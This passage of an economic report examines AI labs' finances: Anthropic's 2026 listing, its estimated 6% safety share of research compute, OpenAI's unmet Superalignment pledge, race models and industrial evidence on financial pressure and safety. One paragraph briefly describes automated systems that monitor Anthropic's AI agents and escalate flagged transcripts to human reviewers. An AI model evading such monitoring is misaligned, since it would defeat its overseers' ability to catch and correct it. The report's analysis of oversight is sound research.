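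Borrowing could be expensive. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, puts Anthropic's bond rating at BB+, one step below investment grade, because the company might not be able to meet its compute commitments. He adds that Anthropic would point to its access to new capital as a large listed company. If it stayed the same size, though, it would need little new capital for several years.

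The seven companies that bought shares privately were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All of them sell chips or computing capacity, or make parts for companies that do, so they have a commercial reason to want Anthropic to keep expanding. Their shares carry almost no votes, so any influence they have comes from their control over prices and deliveries, which matters most to a lab that wants more computers than it has already ordered.

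Employees may have more power than any of these investors. The estimate that Anthropic's reserve would last until November 2030 already counts share-based pay, about $4.4 billion a year, as cash. If Anthropic paid its staff as much again to make up for gains they no longer expected, the reserve would run out about three months earlier. The company could afford that, but money might not keep researchers who wanted to work on the most advanced models.

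A board with full legal control of a company may be unable to use that control if employees resist. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Many employees had expected to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. Loyalty to Altman and anger at the board also played a part, so the episode doesn't show that employees would revolt against slower growth.

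### When a share price falls below $83

Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports that five days later they fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91. The company lost about $650 billion in market value between the opening and that low.

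The fall took no money from Anthropic, because the offering had closed on 20 November and a buyer who paid $111.50 the day before the fall had paid another investor. Reuters links the fall to a wider sell-off in technology shares and worries about AI valuations and interest rates. Fortune reported that the price was about 45% above $83 by 4 December. Anthropic's ability to pay its suppliers barely changed during the fall and recovery.

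The price would fall much further if investors believed that Anthropic had stopped growing. By the earlier estimate, the business would be worth about $91 billion at constant size. Adding the new reserve brings the total to roughly $340 billion, or $19 a share, before subtracting anything for the compute contracts. Shareholders who bought at $83 would lose more than three quarters of their money.

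Even pessimistic forecasts for buyers usually include growth. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculated that someone who bought Anthropic shares at a $2 trillion valuation would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year over ten years, less than US government bonds pay, if revenue was about $82 billion in the first year and then grew as fast as Google's parent did in its best decade. Dina (2026), in *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'*, reports an estimate by the research firm New Constructs that profits would have to reach twice Nvidia's by 2035 to justify the same valuation. Buyers at such prices have good reason to be angry if the company stops expanding, but they can't vote its leaders out.

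A low valuation becomes dangerous when a lab has to sell shares to pay its bills. Anthropic would need about $12 billion in late 2030 under the full contracts. If investors then valued it at $83 billion, on the earlier assumption of a steady $10 billion annual profit, they would want about a seventh of the company for that $12 billion. The existing owners would dislike that, but the company would survive.

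OpenAI has much less protection against a collapse in its valuation, which could make it insolvent quite quickly. If investors valued it at $125 billion, a tenth of what it has been asking, raising $20 billion would mean selling 16% of the company. That money would cover about five months of losses if revenue stayed constant. OpenAI would then have to raise more money, probably at a lower valuation.

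### Growth as a choice

A lab's leaders might reinvest because they expect advanced AI to be worth far more than any dividend. Dylan Patel makes this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of the work people do. He estimates that the labs use about 40% of their compute to serve customers and the rest for research and training. As each computer brings in more revenue, they could keep that split and pay out the profit as dividends and share buybacks. He thinks executives and directors at Anthropic and OpenAI would obviously choose to build AGI instead, because it would be far more profitable. On his view, the labs serve so many customers mainly to pay for more training.

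Dwarkesh Patel gives an example of what this could cost. Suppose a lab has 20 gigawatts of computing capacity, each gigawatt used for customers brings in $100 billion a year, and the lab moves a tenth of its capacity from customers to training. It gives up $200 billion a year. If its leaders believed AGI would be worth $10 trillion to the company, they would expect to gain from the move as long as the extra training raised their chance of building AGI by more than two percentage points. With a payoff that large, almost any research budget can look worthwhile, even if the lab could survive comfortably on a smaller one.

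Dylan Patel is inferring what the boards want, and he concedes that the labs aren't working through such a calculation. He notes that the labs kept adding compute in mid-2026 while their revenue growth levelled off, and concludes that a larger share of the compute must have gone to research. Weaker demand could also explain the levelling off, but Damodaran attributes Anthropic's slowdown partly to a shortage of compute, and a company worried about its immediate survival would presumably have served paying customers first.

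Anthropic's founders may also care more about their mission than about profit. The company has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, so personal greed is a less convincing explanation for their decisions. They still have an interest in growth, since a higher share price would give them more to donate.

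### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Reinvestment alone is not evidence for any of these explanations, because they all predict it. They differ in what they predict a lab would do if its circumstances changed.

| Change | If the lab must grow to survive | If its leaders expect a huge gain | If its leaders think the mission requires being at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reserve covers many years of upkeep | It can slow down | It keeps expanding | It keeps expanding while rivals do |
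| Rivals slow down | It slows down | It tries to get ahead | It slows down |
| New people take control | It keeps expanding | It may change course | It may change course |

Anthropic comes closest to meeting the first condition. It probably has enough money to stay the same size for several years, yet Mowshowitz expects it to need more than the roughly $800 billion of compute he counted in the prospectus. This suggests that Anthropic is choosing to grow rather than being forced to. The evidence would be much stronger if upkeep were known to rise slowly, because a lab whose upkeep tripled every year would have good reason to expand before its reserve ran out.

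There is little evidence on the second. Anthropic says that it would slow down if the whole industry did, which is consistent with being forced to grow or with pursuing its mission, but not with simply wanting the largest gain. But a promise that depends on everyone else is easy to make, and no lab has yet had to keep it. Dylan Patel mentions that OpenAI stopped training for two weeks in 2026, so a pause that short didn't threaten its survival.

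The third could provide the cleanest comparison, because the decision-makers would change while rivals, contracts and costs stayed the same. OpenAI's board lost its confrontation with Altman too quickly to try another policy. At Anthropic, this comparison would become possible if enough founders left for their special share to lapse, or if the founders and the trust disagreed about how fast to expand.

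## Measuring what labs spend on safety

Anthropic has enough money to choose how fast it grows, so it could probably spend more on safety. How much more it could afford depends on what it already spends on safety, which its published costs don't show. The few figures available for any lab come from other sources and measure different things.

### How one lab can have several safety shares

Suppose a lab spends $6 billion a year on research compute and $1 billion on researchers. If safety research takes 20% of the payroll ($200 million) and 6% of the compute ($360 million), it takes 8% of the combined $7 billion. A critic who quoted the 6% and a lab that quoted the 20% would both be correct.

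The safety share also depends on the total it is measured against. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, use a hypothetical lab to show what companies might disclose about their compute. Research that makes models more capable takes 64% of this lab's compute, and other research takes 4%. Another 4% runs filters that check for misuse, and the remaining 28% serves customers or sits idle. If all the "other research" is safety work, the lab's safety share could be any of four figures.

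| What counts as safety | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | 6% | 4% |
| Research and misuse filters | 11% | 8% |

In the 11% figure, the filters count as part of research. Even the lowest figure might be too high, because research that doesn't make models more capable doesn't necessarily make them safer. Westover and Sheffield's *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026) proposes a definition that also excludes some narrow product development from capability research.

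Misuse filters run whenever customers use a model, so a lab that doubled its sales would spend roughly twice as much on them without becoming any more cautious. Security spending is also hard to classify, because a thief could do great harm with a stolen model, but the lab would also lose a very valuable asset and so would pay for good security even if it cared only about profit. The hardest spending to classify is on training that teaches a model to follow instructions and admit when it is unsure. This training probably makes the model safer, and it also makes businesses willing to pay more for it.

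Someone who wants to know how safe a lab's models are should count all of this. This report asks whether financial pressure limits safety, so it needs to count only what a lab spends beyond what it would spend for commercial reasons alone. A lab short of money would be most tempted to cut that part. Westover and Sheffield also prefer a narrow definition of safety work, but for a different reason. They want to limit capability research, and companies could evade a loose rule by relabelling their projects.

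### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the estimate excludes work that improves both safety and capability. It also excludes the separate compute that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are filters like those in Dean and Larsen's example. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative, and it is probably closer to the spending that a lab under pressure would cut than to Anthropic's total safety spending.

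Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share of compute that goes to safety doesn't directly measure its overall safety effort. That is plausible, though complaints from a former OpenAI team suggest that some safety researchers would use more compute if they had it.

A single week is also a short period to judge by. If a large training run had just ended and capability research had used half as much compute, the same safety work would have made up about 11% of the total. A lab could choose a flattering week, although there is no sign that Anthropic did.

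Two reports of the estimate both give 6% as safety's share of Anthropic's research compute, but they differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says that AI-led research took about 12% of Anthropic's research compute. IT之家 gives 12% as the share of AI-led research compute that went to safety, which would mean that safety took a larger share of compute in AI-led research than in Anthropic's research overall.

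It isn't clear whether the 6% includes the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents. IT之家 reports that one of these systems blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and only about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. Almost all of this work is automated, so a count of safety staff would miss most of it.

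Nobody outside Anthropic has checked the estimate. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them the kind of access its internal risk assessors have. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Auditors can at least compare a claim about compute with records of which chips ran which jobs, but no such record exists for researchers' time.

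### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control future AI systems that might be more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to this. They also said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips, even though the team was using far less than promised. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. It disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024.

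The promise was vague, which made it hard to break. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% to 2% for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1% to 2%. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have said it was still on schedule, but it closed the team after ten months, well before the fourth year.

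The promise also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it was much smaller than it sounded. On the most generous reading, OpenAI would set aside 20% of that amount every year. If its total compute grew threefold a year, as its spending did in You's analysis, keeping the promise would have required giving the team about 7% of its compute after one year, 2% after two and less than 1% after three, in mid-2026.

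Anthropic's 6% is therefore hard to compare with either the 20% or the 1% to 2%. Anthropic's estimate covers safety work across the company, as a share of research compute. OpenAI's figures cover one team, and the promise was based on a total that soon became out of date. OpenAI also did other safety work. After the team's leaders left, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company would emphasise rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". The episode is good evidence that OpenAI didn't deliver what it had promised, but it doesn't show how much the company spent on safety in total.

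### Counting what labs publish

Outsiders can also estimate safety's share of research without the labs' help by counting publications. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers listed by Google DeepMind. Finke used a Google language model to estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He then fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share had changed up to 2025.

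The share of publications about safety rose at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, but fell steadily at Anthropic. This surprised Finke, since Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety. The three companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did, so the study is weak evidence about which had the highest share.

Finke acknowledges that a blog post and a research paper take different amounts of work, and that the fall at Anthropic may only mean that its product teams had begun to publish more. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website, which was not included in the study. This omission would make Anthropic's share look too low, and could also explain some of the decline if the company moved more of its safety posts there over time.

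Another reader objected, more seriously, that labs rarely publish the research that improves their best models. Suppose a lab has 100 projects, 10 of them on safety. It publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the others, so safety makes up 40% of its publications but only 10% of its work. If it then keeps half of those 12 secret, the published share rises to 57%, although its work hasn't changed. Finke had expected successful results to be published after about six months, but the reader replied that most never are. If so, only the labs' internal records could fix the problem, because a better sample of public papers would still omit this research.

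### Which labs disclose a figure

OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published any estimate of safety's share of their research compute. OpenAI's 20% was a promise, and the reports of how much of that compute it delivered came from unnamed sources. Anthropic has published an estimate for one week, but no figure in dollars.

Labs have also become more secretive about their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as dataset size or training time for several of their largest systems. Outsiders can still estimate the compute used to train a model, but this doesn't reveal how much additional compute the lab used for safety research.

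In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that labs regularly report how they divide their compute and let outside auditors check the reports. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks that describes perhaps 30 projects the lab does not class as capability research, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute each uses.

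They warn that a determined company could cheat their basic method, but think stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, the stricter method would be accurate enough to confirm that a lab had cut capability research from 66% of its compute to 20%, which is the kind of change they want to verify. It would be much less useful for measuring a safety budget that might be only 4% of the total.

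### What a larger safety budget would have cost Anthropic

Anthropic's estimate is precise enough for a rough check of whether it could afford more safety compute. Its total compute bill in the second quarter of 2026 was $5.6 billion. The 6% of research compute that went to safety cost about $168 million if research made up half of that bill, or $336 million if it made up all of it. Doubling the safety compute would have cost the same amount again, which is 17% to 34% of the quarter's $974 million operating profit.

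However, the 6% comes from a week in July, after the second quarter ended. The table repeats the calculation for the third quarter, when the bill was $9.9 billion. It also includes the earlier assumption that two thirds of compute went to research. The last row uses the third-quarter profit of about $1.4 billion before donation charges, because including them results in a loss.

| Cost of doubling safety compute | Half of compute is research | Two thirds | All |
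|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter, $ million | 168 | 224 | 336 |
| Share of operating profit | 17% | 23% | 34% |
| Third quarter, $ million | 297 | 396 | 594 |
| Share of operating profit without donation charges | 21% | 28% | 41% |

Even the largest of these amounts is less than half a percent of Anthropic's reserve at the end of September. The real cost might have been higher, because compute bought at short notice is expensive. At twice the normal price, the middle estimate for the second quarter would have been $448 million, or 46% of the profit. Anthropic would also have needed people to use the extra compute. Its personnel costs averaged about $300,000 per employee per quarter in the first half of the year, so 100 more researchers would have cost around $30 million a quarter, or somewhat more if researchers earn more than average.

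Anthropic could therefore have doubled its safety compute in mid-2026 without coming close to insolvency. But this assumes it could buy more compute, which was scarce. If it couldn't, it would have had to take the extra safety compute from serving customers or from capability research.

On the two-thirds assumption, doubling safety compute in the second quarter by taking it from customers would have used 12% of the compute that served them. If revenue had fallen in proportion, Anthropic would have lost about $1.4 billion in revenue, more than its operating profit for the quarter. The loss would probably have been smaller, because Anthropic could have turned away its least profitable users first.

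Taking the compute from capability research would have cost no revenue that quarter but would have cut that research by about 6%. Effective compute at the frontier would grow about 16-fold a year if budgets quadrupled annually and methods and chips kept improving at the rates given earlier. At that pace, a cut of this size would put a lab about nine days behind. The delay would be longer if running fewer experiments also slowed the discovery of better methods.

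Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the same choice during a period of very rapid AI progress. In the model, customers benefit when that period ends, and taking compute from capability research delays the end. If the benefit is large enough, customers lose least when all the extra safety compute comes from the compute that serves them. If the benefit is smaller, some should come from capability research too. Gan counts the services that customers lose, whereas a lab deciding for itself would also care about its revenue and its position against rivals. For Anthropic in mid-2026, a nine-day delay might well have been the less damaging option, since its customers had tolerated models that were somewhat behind for months.

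## Whether financial pressure reduces safety spending

Anthropic could have afforded twice as much safety compute in mid-2026, so a shortage of cash can't have limited that spending. Financial pressure might still have come from rivals, who could overtake a lab while it ran extra checks, or from investors, who expect a certain profit. These two pressures would lead to cuts under different conditions.

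| Source of pressure | When a lab would cut safety | What extra cash would change |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of cash | Its reserves are low and investors are reluctant | The cuts would stop |
| Fear of a rival | A rival is close and being first is worth a lot | Little, and the lab might spend the money on going faster |
| Investors' expectations | Its profit is close to what analysts have forecast | Little, because money in the bank doesn't count as profit |

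Doubling safety compute would have used a tiny part of Anthropic's reserve but about 25% of its second-quarter operating profit. If a listed company missed its profit forecast by that much, its share price would probably fall, even if it had plenty of cash. OpenAI is more likely to run short of cash, because it is losing money and has had trouble raising more.

### A race with no money in it

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which no team can run out of money. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

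A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill usually decides the race, so a team gains little by dropping its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. They first assume that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each of the *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*.

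A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. The cut matters only if the team wins, so it costs ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. With μ at 1.5 and *e* at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%. Five teams choose 0.3, and the risk is 70%. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the danger of its own AI, but it gains as much as before from speed.

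If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so less capable teams take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most that much to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it, so a leader that is barely ahead has to give up nearly all its precautions.

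The next table applies the formulas with μ at 1.5.

| Risk of disaster | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's capability | 25% | 70% | 0% | 40% |
| Teams know only their own | 50% | 75% | 33% | 58% |
| Teams know everyone's | 52% | 75% | 30% | 54% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every row, and ignorance is always the safest condition. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

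The teams in this race cut safety even though all of them are solvent and none has investors to please. Evidence that a lab could survive without growing therefore shows only that being careful wouldn't bankrupt it, not that it is free to be careful.

### Labs that can respond to each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, but real labs can watch their rivals and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

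If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader gets only a limited distance ahead of the threshold, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

Firms that start at the threshold do at least as well pacing together as racing together if the rate of disaster is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If profits would grow by 20% a year and safety progresses at half the firms' top speed, pacing does at least as well as racing only when the chance of disaster from racing is at least about one in ten each year. The firms count only their own lost profits, so the public would presumably want them to pace at a far lower risk.

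Contrary to the earlier result about information, Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result for firms that can't restart after stopping. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. If they learn of it only after a delay, or if neither trusts the other to be rational, both may race until a disaster occurs.

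The models' results differ partly because they involve different information about rivals. A firm making a single, final decision acts more recklessly when it knows a rival is close, whereas a firm that sees a rival has slowed down can more safely slow down too. The later models seem to fit labs that compete for years better, although they include only two firms.

Gan (2026) considers larger numbers of labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In this model, labs pass through a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much compute to put into making its models more capable.

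| Labs | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three labs would race at that speed. The figures are therefore not forecasts. In Gan's model, the labs also earn nothing from customers during the period, so they lose no revenue if they stop serving them.

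The model is more useful for showing how labs might respond to a safety requirement. When Gan raises the share of compute that every lab must put into safety from 5% to 25%, the three racing labs put all the rest into capability research. The risk falls from 75% to 54%, but the faster race offsets part of the benefit, so a larger safety budget can improve safety less than its size suggests.

How hard labs race depends on how much they believe they would gain by being first. If an early lead mattered half as much in Gan's model, three labs would put only 8% of their compute into capability research, and the risk would be 49%. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that AI products have few of the network effects that would let a first mover keep its market. The quick changes of leader in autumn 2026 support this. But labs that expect AI to take over AI research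 may still believe the next lead will be permanent.

More money wouldn't necessarily make AI development safer. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving every firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can slow firms down, because some may delay a release to learn from their rivals' experience.

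There is a little evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a two-player game took more risks when they fell behind. A laboratory game is weak evidence of how a company's board would behave, but the result suggests watching the AI developers that are losing ground as well as the richest ones.

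### Evidence from airlines, factories and mines

Other industries have much better data. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 (726 yearly observations). It compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin the year before, controlling for flight length, experience and other conditions. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

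That estimate is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. But the link was stronger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, which makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety. The link was clearest at small airlines. Rose found no clear effect at large ones, perhaps because they had easier access to money or because regulators watched them more closely.

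Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, examined injuries at 2,251 American firms from 2002 to 2009, using 43,721 yearly workplace records. When a firm's debt rose by about 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, injuries the next year were 5.6% higher relative to the average. They caution that this result alone is not strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

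They therefore looked at three events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. A tax holiday in 2004 let companies bring home foreign profits cheaply. The credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 hurt firms whose debts happened to fall due then. Swings in the oil price changed how much money oil companies had for their non-oil businesses. The results imply that a typical increase in cash flow (one standard deviation) lowers injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The oil comparison included only 19 affected firms, but the three events affected largely different companies, so a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain all the results.

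A boom can also make safety worse, even at firms with plenty of money. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that when the price of a metal rose by 1%, injuries per worker at American mines producing it rose by 0.15% and safety violations by 0.13%. Injuries at a mine fell when the price rose for a different metal that its parent company mined elsewhere, which gave the company more cash but no new reason to rush production at that mine.

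Mining is the closest parallel to an AI lab in 2026. A mine that stops work for safety training loses more money when metal is expensive. Similarly, a lab that uses chips for safety tests gives up more revenue when customers are waiting for compute. A rich lab could therefore cut safety work because business is good. Cheaper or more plentiful compute would remove this pressure, but raising money would not.

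### Pressure from investors

Profit forecasts can put pressure on firms that have enough cash. In 2005, for example, eBay's share price fell 22% after its profit per share for the previous quarter was one cent below analysts' forecast, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017) examined whether managers compromise worker safety to meet such forecasts. The sample covered 868 firms and 35,350 yearly workplace records, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

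Caskey and Ozel found that injury rates were about 12% higher at firms that just met or barely beat analysts' earnings forecasts than at other firms. They linked the difference to heavier workloads and to cuts in discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision. They can't rule out that something else affected both profits and injuries, but the pattern fits pressure to reach a target better than it fits a shortage of cash. If a shortage of cash were the cause, the firms that missed their forecasts should have had the most injuries.

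Airlines show a similar pattern. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes research by Madsen of Brigham Young University on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline's results were close to its profit goal, and 7% less likely for every 10% that results were above or below the goal. This complicates Rose's finding that lower profits go with more accidents, because an airline far below its goal was also safer than one just short of it.

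Private equity buyouts provide evidence against a simple link between financial pressure and danger. In a buyout, an investment firm buys a company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, so if a shortage of cash makes workplaces more dangerous, injuries should rise. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) covers 13,452 workplaces of 244 listed American companies bought between 1997 and 2007. Compared with similar workplaces, injuries per employee fell by 11.1% to 15.0% from the four years before the buyout to the four years after. Inspectors also found fewer violations, so the fall wasn't just a result of companies reporting fewer injuries.

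Debt still seems to have mattered, since injuries fell less where buyers had borrowed more, but other changes evidently outweighed its effect. Executives mentioned closer monitoring as one of them. Injuries fell most at companies that many analysts had followed before the buyout. Cohn and colleagues suggest that leaving the stock market may have freed managers from short-term targets, but they call this speculative.

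Evidence from listed companies is mixed on whether investors' attention harms safety. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety at American coal mines worsened sharply under listed owners, mainly where productivity rose most. But *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at firms that more analysts follow, and more discussion of safety when those firms present their results. Analysts may sometimes push managers to cut corners on safety and sometimes catch them doing it.

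Anthropic's listing in November 2026 exposes it to pressure from quarterly forecasts for the first time. The founders' voting control should protect them from the worst of this pressure, but not from employees' worries about the share price.

### How far the comparison reaches

Workplace injuries differ from catastrophic AI failures in ways that weaken the comparison. American workers suffer more than 3.5 million injuries and illnesses a year, and employers must keep records of the serious ones. A manager who cuts safety training may see the result within months. The employer also pays part of the cost through insurance, lost working time and higher wages for dangerous jobs.

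A catastrophic AI failure would be rare, and most of the victims would probably be people outside the lab. A lab could cut the relevant safety work for years and see no harm until a disaster happened. Statistics wouldn't reveal the danger either. Fatal accidents were too rare for precise estimates even in Rose's study of airlines, where the average airline had one about every six years.

Limited liability adds to the problem, because a company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. Removing that risk would be worth $100 billion to society but at most $10 billion to the owners, so they might refuse to spend $20 billion on it. If the lab were close to bankruptcy and worth only $50 billion, removing the risk would be worth at most $500 million to them. Financial weakness can therefore reduce a lab's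 incentive to be safe even before it runs short of cash.

Insurers normally discourage some dangerous behaviour by charging more for it, but they may be unable to do so here. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

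Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link between profit targets and injuries where employers paid more for injuries, where unions were strong, and where firms depended on government contracts. By extrapolation, financial pressure should have more effect on precautions against harms that fall on outsiders, but no study has measured this for AI.

AI developers are also regulated differently from the airlines Rose studied, which had to satisfy federal safety inspectors. Six AI and chip companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to safety controls and audits. As Gan notes, the accord contains no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

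The comparison works better for everyday AI failures, such as faulty code or leaked data, which happen often and annoy paying customers. A lab under pressure might keep spending to prevent those failures but cut its work on catastrophic risks, so its models could seem more reliable while the risk of catastrophe grew. The industrial studies therefore make it plausible that financial pressure reduces AI safety, but the 5% to 15% effects they typically report can't be used to predict how much a lab would cut.

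### Safety that customers pay for

Growth could also increase safety spending. If businesses pay more for models that follow instructions and don't invent facts, a lab earns back what it spends on reliability. A larger lab can also spread the cost of safety research over more revenue.

Some evidence from other industries links safety to higher company value. Cohn and Wardlaw found that when a company's injury rate was one standard deviation higher, its value was 6.1% lower. After buyouts, companies whose injury rates fell more were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for the buyers to sell. Safety may have raised the value of these companies, or well-run companies may have been both safer and more valuable.

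Customers can reward only the safety they notice. They can test whether a model writes working code, but they can't easily tell whether it would behave dangerously in a situation nobody has tried. They may also dislike caution that limits what they can do. The case for growth is therefore strongest for reliability and weakest for research on catastrophic risks, unless a lab uses profits from reliable products to fund that research.

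Contract renewals would directly test whether customers value safety. If they do, a lab should lose more contracts after a publicised safety failure than a rival with similar models and prices loses over the same months. It would also help to know whether customers pay extra for the same model with stronger safeguards or an independent audit.

To show that growth pays for work on catastrophic risks, a lab would have to publish several years of figures on its spending on safety work that has no commercial value. Anthropic's 6% estimate is a possible starting point. If research compute quadrupled and this safety work stayed the same size, its share would fall to 1.5%. If the share held steady, safety compute would quadruple too, which would be good evidence that growth can fund safety.

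Weekly figures could also help identify which pressure matters. A drop in safety compute just before the end of each quarter would suggest that profit forecasts were responsible, while a drop after a rival's release would suggest racing. A lasting rise after Anthropic's share offering would fit an earlier cash shortage, although new data centres opening at the same time could also cause one.

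## What labs did when caution cost them money

Labs don't publish weekly safety figures, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both made decisions that seemed to put caution ahead of revenue or speed. Such decisions are better evidence than statements of principle if the lab really gave something up. Five questions help to judge each case.

1. What did the lab give up? A lost sale or a late launch counts. A promise to give something up later doesn't count yet.
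2. How much did it cost, compared with the lab's profit and reserves?
3. Did the lab act alone? Caution is cheaper when rivals have to wait too.
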